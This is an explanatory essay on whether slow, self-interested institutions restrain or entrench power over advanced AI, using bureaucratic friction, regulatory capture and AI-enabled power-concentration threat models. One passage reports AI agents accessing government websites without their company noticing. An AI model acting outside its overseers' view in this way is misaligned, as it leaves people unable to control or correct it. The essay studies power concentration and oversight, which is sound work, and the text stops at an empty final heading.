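# Whether Large Institutions Restrain or Entrench Power over Advanced AI

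## What institutions, power and restraint mean here

Large companies and governments build, buy and run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who study AI governance disagree about whether these slow, secretive, self-protective organisations restrain their leaders or help them stay in power.

Suppose a president tells an intelligence agency to use its AI system to search phone, travel and bank records and list the journalists and opposition organisers whom prosecutors could charge with something before the election. Who could stop this?

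An analyst could refuse to set up the search. An agency lawyer could delay the paperwork until after the election, and a colleague could tell a newspaper. If they didn't stop the search, a judge could forbid it, the legislature could cut the agency's budget, and voters could remove the president. But the same lawyer could also classify the order, and a slow records office could take a year to give the judge documents. The agency may also have replaced the analyst with software before the order comes.

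### Power and the habits of large institutions

A large institution is a company or state body with so many members that its leaders must act through other people, rules and departments. Until now, doing anything big has required working this way. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

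Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow this idea from the sociologist Max Weber. The part about resistance matters most, because a leader whose orders everyone already agrees with has not yet had to show any power.

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group controls the main political and economic decisions and nobody can remove or overrule it. Writers set different thresholds for it. Stead and Hobbs require that AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that the group uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described it in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi as a small elite gaining de facto control over global political and economic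 decisions. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, defines it as fewer than 25 people controlling the future, and puts the chance of this at about 23% if superintelligent AI arrives this century and obeys its controllers. A committee of forty that nobody could remove would be too large for that definition but might well meet Stead and Hobbs's. The present world meets none of these definitions, since more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP, by 80,000 Hours' figures.

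Much of the argument depends on how large institutions behave. Inertia is an institution's tendency to keep doing what it does and to change slowly, whether its own leaders or outsiders are pushing for change. Bureaucratic friction is the delay, questions, leaks and refusals that a particular order meets from the people who must carry it out.

Opacity is the difficulty of seeing what happens inside an institution, whether for its own leaders (inward opacity) or for outsiders such as courts, regulators and reporters (outward opacity). An example of inward opacity emerged in 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the company did not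 notice at the time. Some outward opacity is deliberate. 80,000 Hours expects powerful people in AI companies and governments to have reasons to hide their activities, especially if they are seeking power for themselves. Some is harder to avoid, because a full account of what an AI system can do may reveal sensitive information.

Institutional self-interest means that an institution, or a part of it, pursues its own survival, budget, revenue, territory or legal safety. The interests of different parts can easily conflict. For example, a company's lawyers and its sales staff may want opposite things from the same AI product. Entrenchment means that those who hold power make it harder to remove or limit them.

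### Who can stop the leader, and who can stop the institution

People discussing whether a company or government is "under control" often conflate two questions. The first is whether anyone inside can stop the leader. Internal restraints include staff who refuse an order and a board that can dismiss the chief executive. The second is whether anyone outside can stop the institution as a whole. External restraints include courts, regulators, legislatures, rivals and electorates. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, and veto players can be inside or outside the institution.

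The answers can come apart in every direction.

| | Outsiders can constrain the institution | Outsiders cannot constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can restrain the leader | An elected government in a mature democracy | An AI company under the White House accord of September 2026, if no other rules applied to it |
| Insiders cannot restrain the leader | An AI company whose head commands a mostly automated workforce, in a state strong enough to step in (hypothetical) | The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, 1975–1979 |

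The head of a mature democracy's government has had to face voters and courts, and to rely on what Stead and Hobbs call a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on their chief. Together, these checks have worked fairly well. 80,000 Hours notes that democracies only rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, and that mature ones almost never suffer coups.

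The White House accord is a commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Görgen, it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. On its own, it therefore provides only internal restraint, and only as much as each board chooses to exercise. The companies are still subject to courts and other laws, so internal restraint is not the only kind they face.

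The obstacle for the hypothetical company is its home government, an outside force that would probably notice the company's growing power and could use force or law to end it. This is the main reason nonplus gives for thinking a takeover led by a company alone is less likely than one involving a head of government.

80,000 Hours uses the Khmer Rouge, which killed a quarter of all Cambodians, as its example of what a few people with unchecked power over a population can do. Even that regime was unchecked only until the end of 1978, when Vietnam invaded and drove it from power within weeks.

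Keeping the questions separate matters because one trait can push the answers in opposite directions. Staff who are good at stalling can delay a court's good order as well as a chief executive's bad one. The answers can also depend on each other, since a leak is an act of internal restraint that often works only because someone outside, such as a judge or an editor, can act on it.

### The actors

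Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The leading ones are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) puts the three within a few months of each other in capability. A 2025 estimate cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) found that they accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

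These companies depend on others for computing power. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Google both develops AI and rents computing power to other developers.

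Among public institutions, the executive branch consists of the head of government, the ministries, the armed forces and the intelligence services. It buys AI and also enforces the rules on those who sell it. Legislatures write those rules and approve spending. Courts decide what the law permits, and their rulings can bind both companies and the executive. Regulators are the agencies that apply the rules to an industry day to day. They sometimes favor the industry's interests over the public's, which is called regulatory capture.

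The familiar limits on states differ in kind from those on companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) notes that constitutions limit what states may do, while companies face market competition and fiduciary duties. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for those whose interests one looks after, which for company directors usually means the firm and its shareholders. A citizen would therefore have quite different grounds for challenging an AI company than for challenging a ministry.

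### Acting through other people

A minister relies on civil servants to carry out policy. They know more about the work than the minister and may care about other things, such as the law or their careers. This is an example of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty a person (the principal) has in getting those who act for them (the agents) to do what they want when the agents know more and want other things.

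Institutions contain long chains of such pairs. Voters are the principals of a government, which is the principal of its officials. In a company, shareholders are the principals of the board, the board is the principal of the chief executive, and the chief executive is the principal of several thousand engineers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as how people keep a government's goals in line with their own, because a government that strays can lose office. It adds that those in power can also put pressure on the people by restricting what they may say.

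The gap between principal and agent, which looks like a defect to a minister, gives the analyst room to refuse in the case of the president's list. So it matters whether a government is following its voters more closely or an agency is following its president more closely. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* raises the prospect of a single person controlling an army of AI agents. If those agents did exactly as told, the president would have complete control over the agency, but voters would have no more control over the president than before.

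AI companies may meet this situation early, because they use their own products first. Internal deployment means a developer using its own AI systems inside the company, often before public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will all be deployed internally first, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview, another internally deployed model, made them four times as productive on average.

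A common definition of internal deployment covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues prefer to count any model that does "privileged tasks" in-house, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Their definition seems more useful for questions of power, because the narrower one excludes a model once it is released, even though the company may still use it to write code for its successor.

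Outsiders see little of this. The California law requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, but in AGORA's text "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company triggers no such report. Large developers must still publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. State officials therefore get only a partial view. The public sees even less because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, which gives this outward opacity a statutory basis.

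### Why lasting control counts as a catastrophe

In law and policy, "catastrophic" usually means mass casualties or enormous damage. The California statute, in AGORA's text, limits the term to risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It excludes lawful federal government activity. A president's use of AI to become irremovable would not count as catastrophic by this measure if it were lawful and bloodless.

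The case for counting concentrated control among the catastrophic risks rests on how long it might last. Past tyrannies have ended because workers struck, soldiers changed sides, the dictator died or a neighbour invaded. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could prevent each of these endings. If machines did all the economic and military work, there would be no workers to strike and no soldiers to change sides. A government run by AI systems could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death, and a single power that dominated the whole world would have no neighbour to invade it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has warned that AI could "create infinitely stable dictatorships", as quoted in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

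*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that nobody has to plan, in which AI displaces people from the economy, culture and government bit by bit until the loss of human influence is effectively irreversible.

These arguments concern what might happen, and the one about strikes depends on nearly complete automation, because a half-automated army still contains people who can refuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the broader objection that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The disputants disagree about the role of large institutions, which hold many of those means and also many of the tools for disabling them.

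### The three positions

The first position is that inertia, opacity and self-interest limit what any leader can do with advanced AI, because every order must pass through people and departments with their own reasons to delay, question or refuse it.

Others hold that the same traits mostly help those already in power keep their positions and resist outside control.

The third view, held by Kulveit and colleagues, is that institutions restrained their leaders as long as leaders needed people's cooperation, and will stop doing so as AI replaces those people.

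## The case that slow, self-interested institutions restrain power

Several writers with different worries have each made part of this case. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025) that a government can become too efficient to remain a liberal democracy. He thinks a liberal state depends on officials being able to argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose.

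### Orders that pass through many people

Livermore thinks it is a mistake to treat a disobedient agent as a fault to fix when the principal is a government, as accounts of the principal-agent problem usually do. He thinks even an elected president should have to get past bureaucrats who object, administrators who ask for reasons and judges who block orders, because they may stop a hasty or tyrannical decision. On his reading, the framers of the US Constitution deliberately made authority hard to use, and they assumed that human beings would staff the offices.

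To carry out the president's order for a list of journalists and organisers, officials have to write a database query, a legal opinion and requests to banks and phone companies, and each of these is somebody's job. An official who doesn't dare to refuse outright can ask for the order in writing or send it for a second legal review. A president who plans to deny the order later may not want to put it in writing.

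An order that needs many officials can fail even if each one is unlikely to refuse. Suppose it needs ten officials, who decide independently and each comply with probability 0.9 (an invented figure). The chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the order would fail almost two times in three. With twenty officials, the chance of success falls to about 0.12. This calculation counts only outright refusal, not slow or poor compliance.

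Livermore's immediate subject was Albania's announced plan to have an AI system choose all of the government's suppliers, for contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. He grants that the case for the plan is strong, since Albania has a known corruption problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical job. But he thinks that even procurement can be political. An official who gives a contract to a cousin is corrupt, but one who sends work to a community that is just starting to gain political influence may be doing something useful, and an algorithm may not be able to tell the difference. Local control over contracts also lets people outside the governing coalition build alliances against it.

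He makes similar arguments about other functions. A caseworker who handles disability benefits can respond to circumstances rule-makers didn't foresee, and an official who issues environmental permits can listen to neighbours' informal complaints. Prosecutors can respond when a community's views on punishment change.

Livermore uses "algocracy" for a government in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, and "algoarchy" for one that has lost the places where officials could resist. An algoarchy could still employ many people if they sat alone in cubicles clicking "approve", with nobody to argue with. He therefore wants to preserve whole institutions in which people can object and persuade each other. He expects this to get harder as the algorithms improve and refusing to use them means giving up more.

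Livermore argues from principle and doesn't count how often foot-dragging has stopped an abuse. His own examples also show that friction can harm people. He notes that the random assignment of a prosecutor or judge can mean the difference between years in prison and supervised release. It's also unclear how a government should decide which functions to keep human. The obvious test is whether a decision involves moral or political questions, but if procurement fails that test, it's hard to think of much that would pass.

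### What leaders can't see

A leader also has to know what to order. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how little early modern rulers knew about the people they governed. Villages measured land and grain in their own units, many people had no fixed surname, and tax collectors couldn't make sense of local customs about who could use which field. States responded by imposing standard measures, permanent surnames, maps and land registers. Scott called the result legibility. Officials in a distant capital could now look up who lived where and what they owned, which made it much easier to tax and conscript people whom the rulers' ignorance had until then partly protected.

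Scott wrote mainly about how states see society, but part of his argument also applies inside organisations. In the work-to-rule strikes he described, staff do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and work almost stops. The rulebook leaves out much of what staff know about getting things done. A leader who knows only the rules depends on skills he can't see and would struggle to command.

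In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs described how officials at each level condense what they hear from the level below, and tend to play up what makes them look good and leave out what doesn't. These losses compound, so if six officials in a row each pass on half of the important facts they receive, the person at the top gets one sixty-fourth of them, or less than 2%. Orders also lose detail on the way down, because leaders give general instructions and each level interprets them to suit itself. Downs concluded that as an organisation grows, its leaders have less control over what it does.

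In the list example, the president may not know that the agency holds ten years of travel records or which of its offices could search them. An analyst who does know can choose not to say so.

Downs recognised that leaders have ways around this. They can set up overlapping sources and compare them, or skip the middle levels and talk to the people doing the work. An AI system that could read every file in the agency would be a far more powerful version of the same remedy.

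A deeper problem with relying on leaders' ignorance is that ignorant leaders can do terrible harm. Scott's worst cases include Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages. The planners didn't understand the farming they were reorganising, and their schemes failed to achieve their aims, but in the Soviet case millions of people died in the famine that followed. Leaders' ignorance seems to give more protection against orders that need precise information, like a list of names, than against orders to scrap an existing system and start again.

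### Rival ambitions

None of this requires officials to be brave or public-spirited. James Madison made that point in Federalist 51 (1788), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He wanted the holders of each office to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that ambition would "counteract ambition". Officeholders should have as little say as possible in each other's appointments and should not depend on each other for their pay. A senator who cares only about his own importance will still fight a president who tries to take over the Senate's powers, because his importance depends on them. Madison thought the legislature would be the strongest branch, so he defended dividing it into two chambers. He also expected the state and federal governments to check each other.

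Madison was writing about branches of government, but his argument also applies to agencies, which compete for money and responsibilities. Downs described them as territorial, defending their areas of policy against other agencies. For example, prosecutors with no strong views about press freedom might still object if an intelligence agency started telling them whom to prosecute.

Self-interest also restrains power within companies. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes how executives can order staff to adopt AI while middle managers control what happens in practice. Managers who expect the technology to shrink their teams can delay or quietly sabotage it. AEI calls this self-preservation and distinguishes it from inertia. The two look the same to an executive but probably need different remedies, since a manager guaranteed her job might stop resisting.

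Companies have their own reasons for caution. A chief executive who wanted to use the firm's AI model to sway an election would alarm its lawyers, who would have to defend the lawsuits, and its sales staff, whose customers might leave. In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung, an AI governance researcher, noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had responded to a backlash from the public and their own employees over some uses of AI. But she was sceptical that technical staff could do much to change company strategy. After Google engineers protested against selling AI to the government, Google said it wouldn't, but Microsoft said it would.

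Rivalry restrains a leader only when the rivals stand to lose from the leader's actions. A legislative majority from the president's party may care more about winning the next election than about protecting the legislature's powers. An intelligence agency might welcome the search for journalists if it brings a larger budget.

### Time to respond

Institutions could also restrain power by adopting AI slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy and society over decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies, and don't expect its effects to be small.

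The argument depends on separating three steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is when people and organisations decide to use the products and learn how to. A tax office gains nothing from a new model until somebody has built a tax product with it, the staff have learned to use the product and the office has rewritten its procedures, perhaps after waiting for the legislature to change the law. Different things limit the speed of each step. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

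They infer that people will have many chances to intervene, because AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it. A better model doesn't remove these chances, since most of the obstacles lie outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about how society as a whole adjusts, not about what holds leaders back, but their argument could easily be extended to leaders. A president who wanted to replace an intelligence agency's analysts with software would first have to get through procurement, security checks and years of reorganisation. Courts and legislators would have time to notice, and the president might have to face another election before the system worked.

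In May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan stressed that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Against attackers they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread widely across society. A president with a dozen loyal aides, a capable model and records the government already holds looks more like an attacker than like the tax office. Slow adoption would still make it hard to automate an army or a civil service, but it would do little to stop a small team from compiling a list from those records.

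The same essay raises a second difficulty. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to deal with AI through ordinary lawmaking, and they are wary of emergency declarations and executive orders that bypass it. But they think paralysis in the US federal government is part of what makes such measures tempting. If they're right, inertia in a legislature can push power towards the executive.

Narayanan has since narrowed his claim for the whole framework. In 2025, he and Kapoor held that it would apply even to AI that improved itself. But in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called it correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. He added that he wasn't losing sleep over the prospect.

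The most recent statement comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation in November. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They call institutions "an important source of stability" but say these need serious reform. They think slowing things down can buy time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give the resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Unlike Livermore, who wants to keep some institutions inefficient permanently, they would like to clear many of the bottlenecks once somebody has worked out how to do it safely.

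### The argument that companies should lead

In a 2018 talk at an Effective Altruism Global conference, Leung argued that private AI labs were better placed than states to lead the early stages of AI governance. Her reasons have little to do with friction, and she favored companies partly because they are quick.

She argued that states wrote laws as if technology stood still, so the laws soon went out of date. Governments also lacked the expertise to judge an uncertain technology, and tended either to regulate too harshly out of fear or to do too little too late. Their authority also stopped at the border. AI companies had the experts and saw new results as they happened. They were also used to working across jurisdictions, since they had staff, suppliers and customers in many countries.

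Leung assumed only that companies pursue profit, and argued that this could lead them to behave well. Clumsy regulation is expensive for firms, as biotechnology companies had learned from product bans and export controls, so a sensible firm would adopt good practices before a government imposed bad ones. A firm that offended the public could lose customers and employees, and every firm needs functioning markets and a stable society to sell into. Her precedents included makers of synthetic DNA, which voluntarily began screening orders for dangerous uses. Screening became US policy a couple of years after most of them had started.

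Two of these premises are in tension. Leung says that firms behave well partly because they fear regulation, but also that states are poor at regulating. Both can be true if states are clumsy rather than weak, since a government that doesn't understand a technology can still ban it. But the argument then depends on governments being able and willing to act, because a company that expected no regulation would lose one of its main reasons to govern itself.

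Leung acknowledged other gaps. Companies can't pass laws, and she thought outside groups would often have to check whether they kept their promises. Public pressure works only if it affects a company's profits, and she accepted that some companies care little about safety and get away with it. When a questioner pointed out that AI labs aren't democratic, she replied that one might trade some democracy for speed and better design. She had no answer to what people could do if a lab went the wrong way. One reader of the published transcript objected that she had caricatured regulation, because regulators can set broad principles, leave the details to experts and make named executives legally responsible.

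### What the position must assume

The calculation with ten officials shows what the friction argument depends on. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Version of the example | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|
| Ten officials, each complying independently with probability 0.9 | 0.35 |
| All ten follow the same legal opinion, which approves the order with probability 0.9 | 0.90 |
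| The leader can replace each official who refuses, once, with someone equally likely to comply | 0.90 |
| Software that always complies does seven of the ten jobs | 0.73 |
| A harmless order, with which each official complies with probability 0.99 | 0.90 |

The argument requires refusals to be independent. If the officials all wait to see what the agency's lawyer says, the president has to persuade only one person, and the other nine add no restraint. Being able to replace people damages the argument just as much. If the president can try one substitute for each official who refuses, the chance of success at each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, which almost cancels the restraint over ten steps.

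Harmful orders also have to meet more resistance than good ones. If officials complied with every order at the same rate of 0.9, they would block almost two-thirds of vaccination campaigns and court-ordered disclosures along with the president's list. But a long chain of officials turns a small difference in judgement into a large difference in outcome. If they comply with harmless orders at a rate of 0.99 and harmful ones at 0.9, the harmless orders succeed 90% of the time and the harmful ones 35%. A long chain also magnifies bad judgement. Officials who are slightly more reluctant to carry out a reform that threatens their jobs than an abuse that doesn't affect them will mostly stop the reform and let the abuse through.

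Finally, people have to remain in the chain. If software does seven of the ten jobs, the order succeeds about 73% of the time, and if software does all ten, the order always succeeds unless the designers built the software to refuse some orders. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen counts as software in this calculation, which is why Livermore doesn't think keeping a human in the loop is enough.

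## The case that large institutions entrench power

The leaders Downs described know less than their staff, but they usually know much more than the voters, party members or shareholders who could in principle remove them. Writers who think large institutions entrench power start from the second gap. In the example of the president's list, they would worry more about whether a judge or a voter can still find out what the agency is doing and stop it than about whether an analyst can stall the president.

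### How leaders become hard to remove

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, which were a hard test for a theory of entrenchment because they were committed to equality among their members.

In the extracts published in English as *Oligarchy* (1966), Michels begins by observing that ten thousand members can't meet every week to debate, so they have to delegate. Early organisations controlled their delegates closely. In the Italian farm workers' movement, a league's chief needed four-fifths of the vote to win office, and could negotiate over wages only after every member had signed a written authority. Many English unions picked delegates in rotation or by lot. These methods fell out of use as the work became harder. A union secretary had to know the law, and in 1906 the German socialists opened a school in Berlin to train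 officials. Members could still vote a trained official out, but they had nobody ready to take over the job.

Leaders could then use the organisation itself to protect their position. They sent the members summary reports while committees settled the important questions in private. Experienced deputies knew how to word a motion and when to put it to a vote. In parts of Germany, leaders took turns nominating each other as congress delegates. When young socialists started their own movement, the party and the unions set up a central committee to guide it and gave the young socialists four of the twelve seats.

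Leaders who were hard to replace could also threaten to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned their seats after a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. OpenAI's directors met a similar problem in November 2023. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave too, and the directors had to take him back within days.

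Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and his claim became known as the iron law of oligarchy. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that full-time officials at least tend to dominate large parties. But in the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, two organised parties competed for its offices for decades and regularly replaced each other.

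Michels conceded that members could replace their leaders, even if they couldn't do without leaders altogether. He thought they mostly did so when a rival leader emerged. His theory therefore allows for a chief executive or party chairman to be removed, but predicts that ordinary members will find the successor about as hard to control.

### Why a few companies can outlobby millions of people

Michels wrote about what happens inside an organisation, while the economist Mancur Olson explained why some interests organise and others don't. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest doesn't give anyone sufficient reason to act on it, because people who do nothing also get the benefit.

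The number of people involved matters a great deal. In a later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson pointed out that when identical members share a benefit, each gets a tenth of whatever one of them achieves for the group if there are ten members, and a millionth if there are a million.

Suppose a rule would save three AI companies $1 billion a year each and cost 100 million households $40 a year each, and that a successful campaign for or against it costs $20 million (all figures are invented). The rule would cost the country a net $1 billion a year. Any one of the companies could pay for the whole campaign itself and save fifty times that amount in the first year. A household that paid for the opposing campaign would spend $20 million to save $40 a year, and one that gave $10 would hardly affect the result.

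Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought they needed "selective incentives", which reward people who contribute or penalise people who don't. A union can make membership a condition of employment, and a medical association can reserve its journal for members. But these incentives are easier to arrange for people who already have a secure position than for the unemployed, who have no workplace to picket. Olson therefore expected collective action, on the whole, to favour people who are already established.

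### What companies want from regulators

The Chicago economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He claimed that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can supply both and ask in return for subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help keeping prices up.

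Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer limits on competitors to cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would take a share. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the number of licensed trucking companies kept falling even though more than 5,000 applications for new licences were filed each year.

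Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways lost most business to trucks on short journeys, so he expected tighter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. The data confirmed this, and states also allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where the roads were better. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But regulators who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones. Stigler also expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members and more of them worked in big cities, but he called the results of that test "not robust". A comparison of licensed and unlicensed occupations fitted his theory better. The licensed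 ones had higher incomes, and their members less often worked for businesses, which have reasons to oppose licensing.

Stigler's article became the classic account of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase. Even admirers think he went too far. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

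Sam Peltzman, another economist, offers a more modest version that probably fits AI better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains his view that a rule can do some good and still protect large firms, because they can more easily afford to comply. Drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which small firms find much harder to afford. Many small US banks closed after the costly Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. This can happen even if no regulator is corrupt. A $20 million safety test would be a small expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. Lawmakers can avoid some of the problem by exempting small firms, as California did with its strictest AI duties.

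Stigler also saw that regulation has drawbacks for the biggest firms. Politicians tend to give small firms more than their market share would bring them. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Regulation also brings delays and gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's affairs. A company that already leads its market might therefore prefer no regulator.

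### From computing power to influence over the rules

Sarah Myers West applied this kind of argument to AI in early 2024, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*. West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power. She argues that a handful of firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour needed to build AI at scale. She argues that they have also influenced AI research for over a decade, by shaping what researchers need to do to advance their careers and what counts as progress. In her view, the push towards ever larger models suits these firms because it increases demand for resources that only they can provide.

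Large AI companies can entrench themselves, the argument goes, because few organisations can pay for the chips, data centres and specialist staff that a frontier model needs. On this account, customers, including governments, come to depend on those few suppliers, which then use that dependence to influence the rules that apply to them.

There is good evidence for the first step. Nvidia and TSMC dominate the supply of AI chips. Most customers rent computing power from cloud providers instead of buying their own machines, and the cloud market is also concentrated. The market tracker Synergy Research Group put worldwide cloud spending at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The table combines Synergy's latest market shares with its first-quarter figures from Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35%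 YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) and the annual changes in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

| Share of world cloud spending | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| The three together | 62% | 63% | 61% |

These shares are an imperfect guide to AI, since AI services make up only about a third of the market and the figures leave out computers that the companies keep for their own use. The three companies also get most of their revenue from other businesses. According to figures in TelecomTV, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet reported combined revenue of about $422 billion for the quarter, of which less than $110 billion came from Amazon Web Services, Azure and Google Cloud. This income lets them build data centres on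 a scale that a firm selling only AI would have to borrow money to match.

The second step is plausible because large organisations find it hard to change software. A hospital that builds its records system around one supplier's model has to move its data, retest everything and retrain its staff before it can switch. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, a United Nations economist, expects this dependence to develop across finance, health care, education and public administration. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), he argues that suppliers' decisions about who gets access, and at what price, then affect society much as government decisions do. He considers Europe especially exposed because, although it leads the world in regulating digital markets, it depends on outside companies for the main AI infrastructure.

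The last step is the least certain, because companies also depend on governments, which are large customers and can pass laws. A company that switched off a tax office's software to win an argument about regulation would lose the contract and might face emergency legislation. A government with three possible suppliers can also threaten to move to another one, although the threat is weaker if moving would take years.

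Companies probably get more influence from what they know than from threats. West argues that, without coordinated global regulation, companies have set up their own forums for writing standards, and that these forums have become the industry's main form of governance. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, describes lawmaking as slow and prone to capture by the best-organised interests. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he uses Olson and Stigler to argue that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He also cites research that regulators often lack the expertise to oversee new technologies and have to ask the regulated industry for guidance. If a ministry asks three developers how to define a dangerous model, they may answer honestly and the resulting definition may still suit all three.

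West and Dickinson largely agree about the danger but want opposite remedies. West wants effective national enforcement and coordinated global governance. Dickinson would rather have judges apply general law, such as the law on fraud or liability for harm, than have legislatures write AI rules that incumbents can influence and agencies will struggle to update. The disagreement depends partly on whether courts can do enough. A person who loses money because of a chatbot's false statement can sue, but no particular person can claim damages for a company's excessive influence. However, a new AI regulator would give the companies one more body to capture.

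### A shared interest in weaker oversight

Fortunato argues that large technology firms and populist movements increasingly want fewer constraints from independent courts, regulators and international bodies. Populist leaders see these bodies as obstacles to decisive action, while technology companies may see them as obstacles to growth or to getting data. His US examples are proposals to weaken independent agencies, reduce antitrust enforcement and limit federal oversight of digital platforms, all of which would leave large technology firms freer.

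The argument doesn't depend on a secret agreement between the two sides, and he doesn't claim there is one. If a president weakens a regulator to control the executive branch more tightly, the companies it supervised benefit whether or not they asked for the change. They may also give something in return, since politicians increasingly rely on digital platforms to reach voters without parties or newspapers.

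But companies benefit from some of the institutions that populists attack. An independent court can block a fine against a company or stop a president from punishing it for refusing an order. A chief executive who helped weaken the courts would be betting that the company would stay in the president's favour. Companies and populists therefore seem to share a stronger interest in weakening regulators, which mostly restrain companies, than in weakening courts, which also protect them.

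### Agencies and ruling parties

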